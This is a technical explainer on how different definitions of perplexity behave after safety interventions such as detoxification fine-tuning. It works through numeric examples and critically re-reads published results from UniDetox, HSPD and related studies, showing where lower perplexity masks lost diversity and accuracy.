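# Why perplexity can improve after a safety intervention, and what the improvement hides

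## What does perplexity measure, and which perplexity is reported?

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a piece of text, and lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers who change a model to make it less harmful often report its perplexity to show that the change did not harm its command of language. After some changes, perplexity falls even though the model's outputs have become less varied and its test scores have dropped.

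Papers use "perplexity" for at least four quantities, which differ in the source of the text and the model used to compute its probabilities. The same change to a model can lower one and raise another, which is part of why perplexity can improve after a safety intervention.

### The interventions

A safety intervention is a change to a model that aims to reduce harmful output. It usually starts from a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Detoxification aims to reduce hateful or abusive text. Other interventions train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or try to remove particular knowledge from it (unlearning).

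Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the original training on a chosen set of texts, so the model assigns those texts higher probability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole answers. In the basic recipe from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), developers first make a model that can follow users' questions, then collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model on them, and finally adjust the language model so that the answers it samples score highly. The last step usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same preference data without a separate reward model, and widens the gap in log-probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one, relative to the gap in the starting model.

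Diversity here means how much a model's outputs differ from one another, especially when it answers the same prompt repeatedly. Mode collapse occurs when those outputs concentrate on a few answers even though many would be valid. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) consider a model collapsed if its answers repeat or resemble one another more often than answers from the population it is meant to represent. By that standard, a model that always names Paris as the capital of France has not collapsed.

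### From next-token probabilities to perplexity

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next place. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and a token with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.61. Perplexity averages the surprise over the N tokens of a text and undoes the logarithm:

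perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens) )

If a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average surprise is 1.386 nats and the perplexity is 4. A uniform choice among four tokens at every step would give the same value, so people read perplexity as a number of equally likely options. Perplexities can be compared only on the same text, tokenized the same way, because some texts are easier to predict than others and a tokenizer that cuts a sentence into more pieces spreads the same total surprise over more tokens.

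To illustrate the remaining definitions, suppose a prompt has four valid continuations, each a single token. In human text they follow the prompt with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the base model has learned these probabilities exactly. A safety intervention then produces a tuned model that assigns them probabilities of 0.90, 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01.

| Continuation | Probability in human text and base model | Surprise under base model | Probability in tuned model | Surprise under tuned model |
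|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.916 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.204 | 0.08 | 2.526 |
| C | 0.20 | 1.609 | 0.01 | 4.605 |
| D | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.01 | 4.605 |

Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution measured by itself. Write P for the human proportions and Q for the tuned model's. The entropy of P is

H(P) = 0.4 × 0.916 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 1.280

and the entropy of Q, by the same sum over its own column, is 0.389. Low entropy means that a few outputs take most of the probability.

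Cross-entropy is the average surprise when the text comes from one distribution and the probabilities from another: H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) ln Q(x). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra surprise that this mismatch causes, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x)/Q(x) ). Splitting the logarithm of the ratio into two terms gives the identity on which most of what follows depends:

H(P, Q) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

Perplexity is the exponential of a cross-entropy, averaged per token when the texts are longer than one token. That cross-entropy is the entropy of the distribution that produced the text plus the KL divergence between that distribution and the scoring model's. Perplexity can therefore fall because the two distributions have come closer together or because the one that produced the text has become less varied.

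### Four quantities with one name

Held-out perplexity is the classic use. People wrote the text, the developers kept it out of the training data, and the model under test supplies the probabilities. In the example the base model has a held-out perplexity of exp(1.280) = 3.60. For the tuned model the sum is

0.4 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.526 + 0.2 × 4.605 + 0.1 × 4.605 = 2.181

and exp(2.181) = 8.86. By this measure the intervention made the model much worse at predicting what people write.

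Generation perplexity swaps the roles. The model under test writes the text, and a separate scorer model supplies the probabilities. With the base model as scorer, the tuned model's outputs have an average surprise of

0.90 × 0.916 + 0.08 × 1.204 + 0.01 × 1.609 + 0.01 × 2.303 = 0.960

which gives a generation perplexity of 2.61. The base model's own outputs would score 3.60, so the intervention appears to have helped. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for language models that generate text by diffusion (repeated refinement of a whole passage), warns explicitly against treating this number as the generating model's held-out perplexity. The confusion is easy to fall into, because a results table may head the column simply "PPL": in the detoxification experiment of Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, the perplexity that stands for "language modeling ability" is the one that the model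 LLaMA2-7B assigns to the detoxified models' outputs.

A model can also score its own output, in which case its perplexity is the exponential of its entropy. This is exp(0.389) = 1.48 for the tuned model and 3.60 for the base model. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, call this quantity the branching factor and interpret it as the effective number of plausible next tokens. They estimated it from 50 sampled outputs per prompt, after cutting off the least likely tokens, and found it roughly two to five times lower in aligned Llama models (those with instruction tuning and RLHF) than in the corresponding base models. The drop in the example, a factor of 2.4, is within that range. A low branching factor means the model's output distribution is narrow, whether or not the model predicts other text well.

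The base model's perplexity on the training text is a property of the data, and researchers can compute it before any tuning. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) reports it for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, with the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B as the starting model. Average perplexity was 4.83 for the dataset's reference answers, 1.69 for the model's rephrasings of those answers in its own style, and 1.16 for correct answers the model generated itself. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports the same pattern in models that handle images as well as text. Reasoning examples the model produced during reinforcement learning had lower perplexity under the base model than examples written by GPT-4o. In this literature, "low-perplexity training" means training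 on text that the model already found likely, and the term does not indicate how the trained model will score.

In the four-continuation example, a training set that contained the continuations in the proportions 0.90, 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01 would have a perplexity of 2.61 under the base model. A tuned model that reproduced the training set exactly would have the same generation perplexity, because the base model scores text with the same proportions in both cases.

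| Quantity | Writer of the text | Source of the probabilities | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out perplexity | People | Model under test | 3.60 | 8.86 |
| Generation perplexity | Model under test | Scorer model (here the base model) | 3.60 | 2.61 |
| Perplexity on own output | Model under test | The same model | 3.60 | 1.48 |
| Base model's perplexity on training text | Whoever wrote the training set | Base model | 2.61 | Does not apply |

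### Why generation perplexity does not penalise missing answers

In held-out perplexity the human text stays fixed, and so does its entropy. Every change in the score therefore comes from D(P‖Q), the model's divergence from the human distribution. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, point out that generation perplexity lacks this anchor, because the entropy term now belongs to the model under test. If R is the scorer model, the cross-entropy becomes

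H(Q, R) = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

and both terms move when the model changes. Before tuning, the example gives 1.280 + 0, since the base model matches itself perfectly. After tuning it gives 0.389 + 0.571. The tuned model has moved away from the scorer, by 0.571, and still its score has improved, because its entropy fell by 0.891.

In *Generative Frontiers*, Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) show that lowering the entropy by δ at a fixed divergence divides generation perplexity by exp(δ). A drop of 0.3 per token would therefore cut the score by about a quarter. Lowering the sampling temperature, which sharpens the next-token probabilities, can produce such a drop without retraining. Pynadath and colleagues show that small temperature adjustments reversed the ranking of three diffusion language models while the variety of words within each text stayed in a reasonable range. In the four-continuation example,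 sampling the untouched base model at half the usual temperature lowers its generation perplexity from 3.60 to 3.13. Comparing generation perplexity before and after a safety intervention is therefore uninformative unless both models generate under the same settings. Even then, the comparison does not separate the entropy term from the divergence.

KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. The forward divergence, D(P‖Q), puts the target first and averages over what people write, while the reverse divergence, D(Q‖P), puts the model first and averages over what the model writes. People choose continuation C 20% of the time and the tuned model chooses it 1% of the time, so C adds 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.01) = 0.60 to the forward divergence but 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.2) = −0.03 to the reverse. If the tuned model gave C zero probability, the forward divergence and the held-out perplexity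 would both be infinite, while C would add zero to the reverse divergence.

For this reason textbooks call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". Lambert shows that SFT minimises a forward KL and RLHF a reverse one. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning does not switch to forward KL because that would require sampling directly from the target distribution, which nobody can do.

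Franca and Tong describe both terms of generation perplexity as favouring concentrated outputs, but the example suggests this is imprecise for reverse KL. Reverse KL is smallest when the model matches the scorer completely, so it rose as the tuned model narrowed. Generation perplexity still improved because entropy fell by more. This does not affect their main result, a proof that generation perplexity is lowest when the generator always emits the scorer's single most likely text. In the example, that means answering A every time, which scores 1/0.4 = 2.50, compared with 2.61 for the tuned model and 3.60 for a model that reproduces the scorer's whole distribution.

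The same paper tested how little a generator needs to do to score well. One generator cycles through the 400 most common tokens of a web-text corpus in a fixed order, producing the same string of unconnected words and punctuation every time. Its generation perplexity was 19.6, compared with 20.7 for Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 17.1 for real web text. On a corpus of news sentences, cycling through 64 tokens scored 29.4, while real text scored 56.9. Franca and Tong built these generators to expose the measure's weakness. A detoxified model writes nothing like them, but they show that text can score low without being coherent. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) notes that, in ordinary use, lower generation perplexity tends to go with text that people find more fluent. The measure is also easy to compute, since it needs only samples and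 a scorer.

Generation perplexity scores outputs one at a time and averages the scores. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) argues that a model is therefore never penalized for repeating its best-scoring output. Drawing more samples does not fix this. Many papers also report the average variety of words within each text, to guard against repetition. *Open CDLM* proves that the two scores together are still not enough, because for any distribution over a finite collection of texts of equal length, some distribution over at most three of those texts has exactly the same two scores.

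Held-out perplexity does constrain diversity. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the probability that two independently drawn answers match differs between model and target by at most the square root of the forward KL divergence. In the example, two human answers match with probability 0.30 and two answers from the tuned model match with probability 0.82. The gap of 0.52 is well within the limit of √0.902 ≈ 0.95. The limit is loose when the model is this far from the target, but it shrinks to zero as held-out perplexity approaches the lowest value that the human text allows.

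A rise in held-out perplexity still doesn't prove that the model was damaged, because human text contains what a safety intervention is meant to remove. Suppose that continuation D is an insult, and that a more careful intervention gives the four continuations probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.01. The three harmless continuations keep their proportions, but held-out perplexity rises from 3.60 to 4.16 and generation perplexity falls from 3.60 to 3.25. These changes are in the same directions as when the model lost nearly everything except A, but smaller.

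## When has perplexity improved after a safety intervention?

The clearest published case is UniDetox, a detoxification method from Lu and colleagues. At the higher of two learning rates, it lowered generation perplexity but also reduced diversity and scores on a knowledge test in all four of the main models tested. In most other detoxification experiments, perplexity rose or barely changed, including some where diversity fell just as far.

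### How UniDetox works

Most earlier methods require developers to train a separate toxic copy or module for each model and then tune its settings. Lu and colleagues wanted a single set of texts that would detoxify any model. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 XL, an open model from 2019, on 25,150 examples of hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. They then sampled new text, scoring each token by the logarithm of its probability under the original model minus the logarithm of its probability under the toxic copy. This favours tokens that the fine-tuning made less likely. Text sampled from the difference alone is often incoherent, so they also discarded tokens that were far less probable under the original model than its most likely token. This produced 640 texts of up to 256 tokens, and the examples in the paper read like news reports and web articles.

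The reason to expect such text to detoxify a model comes from a first-order approximation. Let τ be the difference between the parameters of the toxic copy and those of the base model. If τ is small, then for any text x

ln p_toxic(x) ≈ ln p_base(x) + τ · ∇ ln p_base(x)

and the score of x, which is ln p_base(x) − ln p_toxic(x), is roughly −τ · ∇ ln p_base(x). One step of fine-tuning on x moves the parameters in the direction ∇ ln p_base(x). A text with a high score therefore pushes the model away from its toxic copy. This argument covers GPT-2 XL only. For other models, Lu and colleagues relied on earlier findings that synthetic training data made with one network also works for others, and on their own experiments.

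Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL itself and three larger base models, OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B. Training ran for 3,000 steps of eight texts each at a learning rate of 5e-5, so each model saw every text about 37 times. They tested the models by prompting them with 940 statements about social groups from the ToxiGen dataset. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, of at most 20 tokens each, and they used LLaMA2-7B to compute perplexity.

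In the table below, toxicity is the share of prompts for which the classifier Detoxify rated at least one of the 25 continuations as toxic. It is measured only for the groups that the hate-speech data covered. Distinct-2 measures diversity, as roughly the share of two-word sequences in the 25 continuations that are distinct. MMLU is a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | MMLU accuracy |
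|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.53 → 0.40 | 17.28 → 10.38 | 0.43 → 0.37 | 32.07% → 31.42% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.78 → 0.28 | 17.30 → 10.62 | 0.41 → 0.27 | 34.36% → 30.18% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.60 → 0.33 | 10.69 → 7.85 | 0.43 → 0.23 | 39.32% → 33.96% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.58 → 0.29 | 8.56 → 7.70 | 0.42 → 0.24 | 41.74% → 36.25% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. OPT-6.7B lost 45% of its advantage over guessing, Falcon-7B lost 37% and LLaMA2-7B lost 33%.

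The fall in perplexity is a poor predictor of the losses in diversity and accuracy. GPT-2 XL had the largest proportional fall in perplexity, 40%, but the smallest losses in both. In LLaMA2-7B, perplexity fell by only 10%, while distinct-2, a measure of diversity, fell by 43%.

LLaMA2-7B's row is the easiest to interpret because LLaMA2-7B is also the scorer. Before fine-tuning, it was scoring its own output, so the divergence between writer and scorer was close to zero. It wasn't exactly zero because the experiment used nucleus sampling, which drops the least likely tokens. Fine-tuning could hardly reduce that divergence further, so the fall in perplexity from 8.56 to 7.70 almost certainly comes from lower entropy. The outputs of the other three models may also have moved closer to the kind of text that LLaMA2-7B assigns high probability to.

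Toxicity fell sharply, including for groups that the hate-speech data left out. For statements about people with disabilities, OPT-6.7B's score fell from 0.82 to 0.17. A second classifier, Perspective API, gave a similar result, with LLaMA2-7B's score falling from 0.42 to 0.14. However, part of the fall could be a by-product of lower diversity, because the measure takes the worst of 25 continuations. Suppose a model generates a toxic continuation 3% of the time on every prompt. With 25 continuations per prompt, it will generate at least one toxic continuation on 53% of prompts. A second model that always generates the same continuation for a given prompt, with 3% of those continuations toxic, would generate toxic text just as often but score only 3%.

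Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the higher learning rate "compromises diversity" in GPT-2 XL. They conclude, for all the models, that UniDetox keeps text fluent "with only a minor impact on its diversity". This is fair for GPT-2 XL, but Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B lost more than 40% of their distinct-2 score.

The sample outputs in the paper's appendix also suggest a larger effect. Lu and colleagues print five continuations of one prompt from each detoxified model. Two of OPT-6.7B's continuations match two of GPT-2 XL's word for word, including an invented news story that begins "That is the sentiment behind a new study released Wednesday", even though the models differ in size and come from different developers. Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *From One to Many*, a study of detoxification in nine languages, that low perplexity combined with low diversity is a sign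 of repetitive text.

### A lower learning rate and plain GPT-2 text

Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models at a learning rate of 1e-5, a fifth of the earlier rate, and the results were less uniform. Perplexity fell slightly in GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B, rose slightly in LLaMA2-7B and tripled in Falcon-7B. Two further runs help to interpret these results. One is a control trained on plain samples from GPT-2 XL, with no toxic copy involved. The other loosens the plausibility constraint to keep any token with at least 5% of the top token's probability, compared with 10% in the main experiments.

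| Model | Training text | Steps | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | None | – | 17.30 | 0.41 | 34.36% |
| OPT-6.7B | Plain GPT-2 samples | 2,000 | 21.37 | 0.38 | 34.16% |
| OPT-6.7B | UniDetox, 10% constraint | 5,000 | 16.57 | 0.38 | 34.10% |
| Falcon-7B | None | – | 10.69 | 0.43 | 39.32% |
| Falcon-7B | Plain GPT-2 samples | 2,000 | 17.15 | 0.35 | 34.49% |
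| Falcon-7B | UniDetox, 10% constraint | 5,000 | 31.61 | 0.33 | 33.57% |
| Falcon-7B | UniDetox, 5% constraint | 2,000 | 14.87 | 0.44 | 36.19% |
| LLaMA2-7B | None | – | 8.56 | 0.42 | 41.74% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Plain GPT-2 samples | 2,000 | 8.37 | 0.39 | 37.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | UniDetox, 10% constraint | 5,000 | 9.04 | 0.39 | 37.30% |
| LLaMA2-7B | UniDetox, 5% constraint | 2,000 | 10.33 | 0.42 | 38.60% |

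Falcon-7B's results are hard to reconcile with using perplexity as a measure of damage. Its perplexity was 7.85 after training at the higher learning rate and 31.61 after training at the lower one, but its MMLU accuracy was almost the same, at 33.96% and 33.57% respectively.

The control suggests that most of the lost accuracy comes from fine-tuning a newer model on text from an older, weaker one, not from detoxification. Fine-tuning on plain GPT-2 samples lowered LLaMA2-7B's MMLU accuracy by 4.0 points, while the UniDetox texts lowered it by 4.4 points with more than twice as many training steps. For Falcon-7B, the losses were 4.8 and 5.8 points. The plain samples also lowered toxicity, from 0.78 to 0.61 for OPT-6.7B and from 0.60 to 0.46 for Falcon-7B. Lu and colleagues ran this control only at the lower learning rate, and the large falls in perplexity happened at the higher one, so it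 is unknown whether plain samples would also have produced them.

With the looser constraint, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B kept all of their distinct-2 score and more of their accuracy, and both had higher perplexity than before the intervention. They were also more toxic (0.47 and 0.52) than the models trained at the higher learning rate (0.33 and 0.29). Lu and colleagues conclude that the constraint makes little difference in most cases, which is hard to reconcile with Falcon-7B's scores. But the runs with the looser constraint also had only 2,000 training steps, compared with 5,000 for the others, and the shorter training could explain the preserved diversity equally well.

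The table omits the looser constraint for OPT-6.7B because that result is unreliable. In the conference version of the paper, the rows for GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B are identical in every column except MMLU, including the standard deviations, so at least one of them is probably a copying error. If the GPT-2 XL row were correct, detoxification would have raised that model's toxicity from 0.53 to 0.62.

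### The chat version of LLaMA2

LLaMA2-7B-chat is the version of LLaMA2-7B that Meta tuned to follow instructions and trained with RLHF. Before any detoxification, its generation perplexity in the same test was 3.77, compared with 8.56 for the base model. This is the biggest gap of its kind in the paper, and it came with very little of the damage that UniDetox caused. Distinct-2 was 0.38 instead of 0.42, toxicity was 0.39 instead of 0.58, and MMLU accuracy was higher, at 43.44%. The base model again scored the text, so the gap reflects a large drop in entropy that Distinct-2 barely captures. This drop is consistent with the narrow next-token distributions that Yang, Li and Holtzman measured in aligned Llama models.

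Fine-tuning the chat model on the UniDetox texts raised its perplexity, from 3.77 to 7.21 at the higher learning rate. At that rate, distinct-2 fell to 0.22 and MMLU accuracy to 36.32%. The base model had nearly the same scores after the same treatment, with a perplexity of 7.70, a distinct-2 of 0.24 and an accuracy of 36.25%. The base model appears to have improved and the chat model to have got worse only because they started from different perplexities.

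At the lower learning rate, the chat model's perplexity reached 14.57 and its toxicity rose from 0.39 to 0.44. Training on GPT-2's prose apparently undid some of the model's earlier safety training.

A rise in perplexity does not prove harm either. Lu and colleagues applied DExperts to the same chat model. During generation, this method lowers the probabilities of tokens that a toxic copy of the model is more likely to produce. Perplexity more than doubled, to 8.55, but MMLU accuracy stayed at 43.76%, and toxicity on the groups outside the hate-speech data fell from 0.26 to 0.18.

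### Perplexity as a limit on rival methods

Lu and colleagues also used perplexity to tune the methods they compared with UniDetox. These included DExperts; LM-Steer, which shifts word embeddings during generation; and Task Arithmetic, which subtracts τ from the model's parameters. Each method has a setting for the strength of detoxification. Lu and colleagues chose the setting that gave the lowest toxicity while keeping perplexity no more than 10% above the highest value that UniDetox had reached at either learning rate.

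The rule was meant to compare methods at similar fluency. But if a method lowers perplexity by narrowing the outputs, a limit based on its perplexity penalises methods that preserve diversity. For GPT-2 XL, the limit is 1.1 × 15.23 = 16.75, below the untouched model's perplexity of 17.28. The DExperts strength chosen for this model was 0.1, compared with 1.5 to 1.8 for the other three, and toxicity fell only from 0.53 to 0.50. Distinct-2 rose slightly to 0.44.

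On Falcon-7B the limit had the opposite effect. UniDetox's own score of 31.61 pushed it up to 34.8, so the rival methods could run at high strength. DExperts reached a toxicity of 0.30 with a perplexity of 28.71, against 0.33 and 7.85 for UniDetox at the higher learning rate. By perplexity UniDetox looks far better. By the other measures DExperts does, with a distinct-2 of 0.38 against 0.23 and an accuracy of 37.88% against 33.96%. (Some of the published scores for rival methods on GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B exceed the limit, so Lu and colleagues must have applied it loosely or to other data.)

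### Other detoxification results

Perplexity can fall without any training. Lu and colleagues also tested a safety preprompt, an instruction to write neutrally and respectfully that they placed before each prompt. With the longer of two versions, GPT-2 XL's perplexity fell from 17.28 to 13.51. Taken alone, that drop would look like an improvement in fluency, but the model's distinct-2 score also fell, from 0.43 to 0.19, and its toxicity rose from 0.53 to 0.63. In LLaMA2-7B, the same instruction cut distinct-2 to 0.17 but raised perplexity from 8.56 to 11.24.

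Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, repeated the UniDetox experiment with the texts its developers had released, and compared UniDetox with their own method, HSPD. In HSPD, a language model rewrites hate speech in harmless words while a smaller model, trained on the hate speech, indicates which tokens to suppress. Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned the target models on 640 of the rewritten texts. They ran the same kind of test as before on both methods, again with LLaMA2-7B as the scorer.

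| Model | Perplexity before | After UniDetox | After HSPD | Distinct-2 before | After UniDetox | After HSPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 17.53 | 11.30 | 21.45 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| OPT-6.7B | 16.67 | 10.94 | 22.87 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.72 | 10.74 | 24.96 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7.46 | 7.04 | 18.42 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The UniDetox result mostly held up, except in Falcon-7B, whose perplexity did not change even though it lost nearly half of its distinct-2 score and 4.6 points on MMLU. HSPD reduced diversity even more and raised perplexity in every model, more than doubling it in two of them. It also detoxified more effectively, reducing LLaMA2-7B's toxicity from 0.59 to 0.16, compared with 0.28 for UniDetox.

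Whether perplexity rises or falls seems to depend more on the style of the training text than on how far the outputs narrow. Shao and colleagues' tests of HSPD's components support this. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on texts rewritten at a fixed sampling temperature of 0.7 lowered its perplexity from 17.53 to 16.45. The full method, which samples at six temperatures up to 1.5 and keeps the best candidate, raised it to 21.45. Distinct-2 fell in both cases, to 0.29 with the fixed temperature and 0.22 with the full method.

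Shao and colleagues deny that their models suffered mode collapse and attribute the lower distinct-n scores to "more moderate vocabulary". Their evidence is weak. They searched GPT-2 XL's outputs for stock refusal phrases, such as "as an AI", and found no real refusals, but that check would miss a model that gives the same polite continuation 25 times. The drop in toxic words can't explain the lower scores either. By their count, words from a list of toxic terms fell from 38 to 23 per thousand tokens, and removing 15 words in a thousand can change only about 3% of two-word sequences. They concede elsewhere that stronger detoxification may make outputs "more conservative or template-like".

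The UniDetox paper also tests two newer base models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3.1-8B, but leaves out perplexity on the grounds that LLaMA2-7B, which would compute it, is weaker than the models being scored. The remaining measures do not favour UniDetox. It lowered LLaMA3.1-8B's MMLU score by 8.7 points and its distinct-2 score from 0.41 to 0.29. Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score fell by 5.6 points, while its toxicity barely fell, from 0.39 to 0.38.

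Other studies, such as *Breaking mBad!* (Beniwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025), compute perplexity from the detoxified model's own probabilities, so their perplexities are not comparable with these. Beniwal and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual models on harmless sentences in one language and tested whether toxicity also fell in others. Perplexity improved in some cases, most of all for Hindi in Aya Expanse 8B, but got worse overall when they trained on all seven languages together or on small subsets of the data. In Aya Expanse 8B, however, training on Hindi raised toxicity by an average of 9.6 points across the languages tested, and toxicity in Hindi itself rose slightly when averaged over all the training languages. Beniwal and colleagues evaluated the models only on toxicity and perplexity, so they would have missed any narrowing of the outputs.

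Klein and Nabi (2024), in *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, made perplexity part of the training objective and found that held-out perplexity barely changed. For each sentence in their data, another language model wrote several harmless paraphrases and several toxic ones. Fine-tuning then moved the perplexities of the harmless versions towards their average and those of the toxic versions away from it. In Mistral-7B, this reduced the share of toxic outputs from 33.1% to 4.3%. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, rose from 7.20 to 7.27.

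Perplexity rose more on other held-out text, and the rise grew with the proportion of toxic sentences. It went from 3.03 to 3.59 on a set with no toxic sentences and from 5.04 to 7.94 on a set with only toxic sentences. Detoxification should raise perplexity more on toxic text, but the 18% rise on harmless sentences is a side effect that the WikiText-2 figure does not show.

Diversity in Mistral-7B hardly changed (distinct-2 went from 0.59 to 0.60), and most benchmark scores moved by a point or two. The method affected other models more. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, distinct-2 fell from 0.54 to 0.41. In Llama-2-7B, the similarity between prompt and continuation dropped from 0.84 to 0.24, and Klein and Nabi associate values below about 0.3 with degenerate text. They report held-out perplexity only for Mistral-7B.

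They also tried each half of the objective separately. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B only to make toxic paraphrases less likely brought toxicity to zero, but the model then produced only strings of single characters. Fine-tuning it only to lower its perplexity on the harmless paraphrases nearly doubled the share of toxic outputs, from 33.1% to 65.1%, because the test prompts were toxic and the model had become more likely to repeat them.

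## Why does fine-tuning on likely text lower perplexity?

Fine-tuning makes a model's outputs resemble its training text. If the scorer model assigns that text high probability, it usually assigns the outputs high probability too, so generation perplexity falls. Repeated training on a small set of texts also makes the outputs less varied, but this lowers perplexity only if the scorer assigns high probability to the wordings that become more common. UniDetox trained repeatedly on a small set of likely texts, and its published runs do not fully separate the effect of likely text from that of repetition, though several results suggest that repetition caused much of the lost diversity.

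### How UniDetox chooses its text

UniDetox samples its training text from GPT-2 XL one token at a time. At each position, the plausibility constraint keeps a token x only if

p_base(x) ≥ α × (probability of the likeliest token)

Lu and colleagues set α to 0.1 in their main experiments, so every token they keep is at least one-tenth as likely as the most likely token.

The constraint determines which tokens remain, but not how often each remaining token appears. Suppose the base model gives six tokens the probabilities 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.03. With α at 0.1, the cutoff is 0.05, which excludes the last two.

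| Sampling rule | Average surprise under base model | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All six tokens, by base probability | 1.389 | 4.01 |
| Four survivors, by base probability | 1.242 | 3.46 |
| Four survivors, equally often | 1.681 | 5.37 |
| All six tokens, equally often | 2.242 | 9.41 |

UniDetox samples the remaining tokens in proportion to p_base(x) / p_toxic(x), the ratio of their probabilities under the original model and its toxic copy. Where the hate-speech training changed nothing, this ratio is 1 for all four remaining tokens, so they appear equally often and perplexity rises to 5.37. If the toxic copy gives the most likely token a higher probability than the original does, sampling shifts even further towards the less likely of the four. Lowering α to 0.05, as Lu and colleagues did in one set of runs, brings back the last two tokens and gives the fourth row of the table.

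The constraint has a stronger effect where the base model is confident. If the token probabilities are 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the constraint leaves only the first token, and perplexity falls from 1.53 to 1.11. A text with three such positions for every uncertain one would have a perplexity of 1.65 if the remaining tokens appeared equally often, against 1.95 for plain sampling. With equal numbers of the two kinds of position, the difference would almost disappear, with 2.44 for the constrained text and 2.48 for plain sampling. Lu and colleagues do not report the perplexity of their 640 texts, so it is unclear whether these were more likely than plain GPT-2 samples.

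The style of the texts may matter as much as the constraint. The list of most distinctive words in the UniDetox texts begins with "mr", "said", "new" and "ms", while the list for plain GPT-2 samples begins with "said", "new", "one" and "people". The UniDetox texts are apparently closer to newspaper prose. Of the five examples in the paper, one ends with a news site's newsletter sign-up form and another contains the same sentence twice in a row. Boilerplate and repeated sentences are easy for almost any language model to predict.

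### From the training text to the model's outputs

*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) analyses what SFT does when a model trains on its own samples after a sampling rule has removed the unlikely tokens. At the ordinary sampling temperature, the loss at each position splits into

−ln(total probability the model gives the survivors) + D(proportions in the training text ‖ model's proportions among the survivors) + a constant

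In the six-token example, the base model gives the four surviving tokens a total probability of 0.93, so the first term is 0.07. Training can remove this term by moving the other 7% of the probability onto those tokens, so a rule that had applied only during sampling becomes part of the model.

The second term pulls the surviving tokens towards their proportions in the training text. If the four tokens appear equally often there, a model that learned this perfectly would have an entropy of ln 4 = 1.386, almost the same as the 1.389 it started with. It would lose its rare tokens at this position with almost no loss of variety. At a confident position, where only one token survives, it would lose all its variety.

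Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested how the likelihood of the training text affects the likelihood of the outputs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on answers to a set of general questions. The answers came from the model itself, from four models of similar size (Llama among them), or from people. They then used the untuned model to score each tuned version's answers to about 1,500 new questions.

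| Writer of the training answers | Untuned model's median perplexity on such answers | Untuned model's mean perplexity on the tuned model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 1.32 | 1.26 |
| Four models | 2.60 (for the other models' answers) | 1.38 |
| People | 7.04 | 2.68 |

Before tuning, the model's outputs had a perplexity of 1.30. Training on its own answers lowered this slightly, while training on human answers doubled it. Similarly, the perplexity of Llama 3.1 70B's outputs fell from 1.20 to 1.15 after training on its own answers and rose to 2.41 after training on human ones. Both models were also worse at predicting human answers after training on a single model's answers than after training on answers from several models. The tuned models with higher generation perplexity therefore had lower held-out perplexity.

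A scorer can also assign high probability to text that another model generated. In the first column, Llama 3.1 8B predicted other models' answers much better than human answers. Models trained on similar web text learn similar probabilities, so a token that is likely under one model is usually likely under another. Part of the gap comes from sampling, because Schaffelder and Gatt generated the answers at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens. In the UniDetox experiment, the scorer was LLaMA2-7B, and the training text also came from a different model, GPT-2 XL.

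### Repetition of the same 640 texts

UniDetox's main runs trained on the same 640 texts about 37 times. Fine-tuning this long on so little text can narrow a model's predictions whether or not the text is likely.

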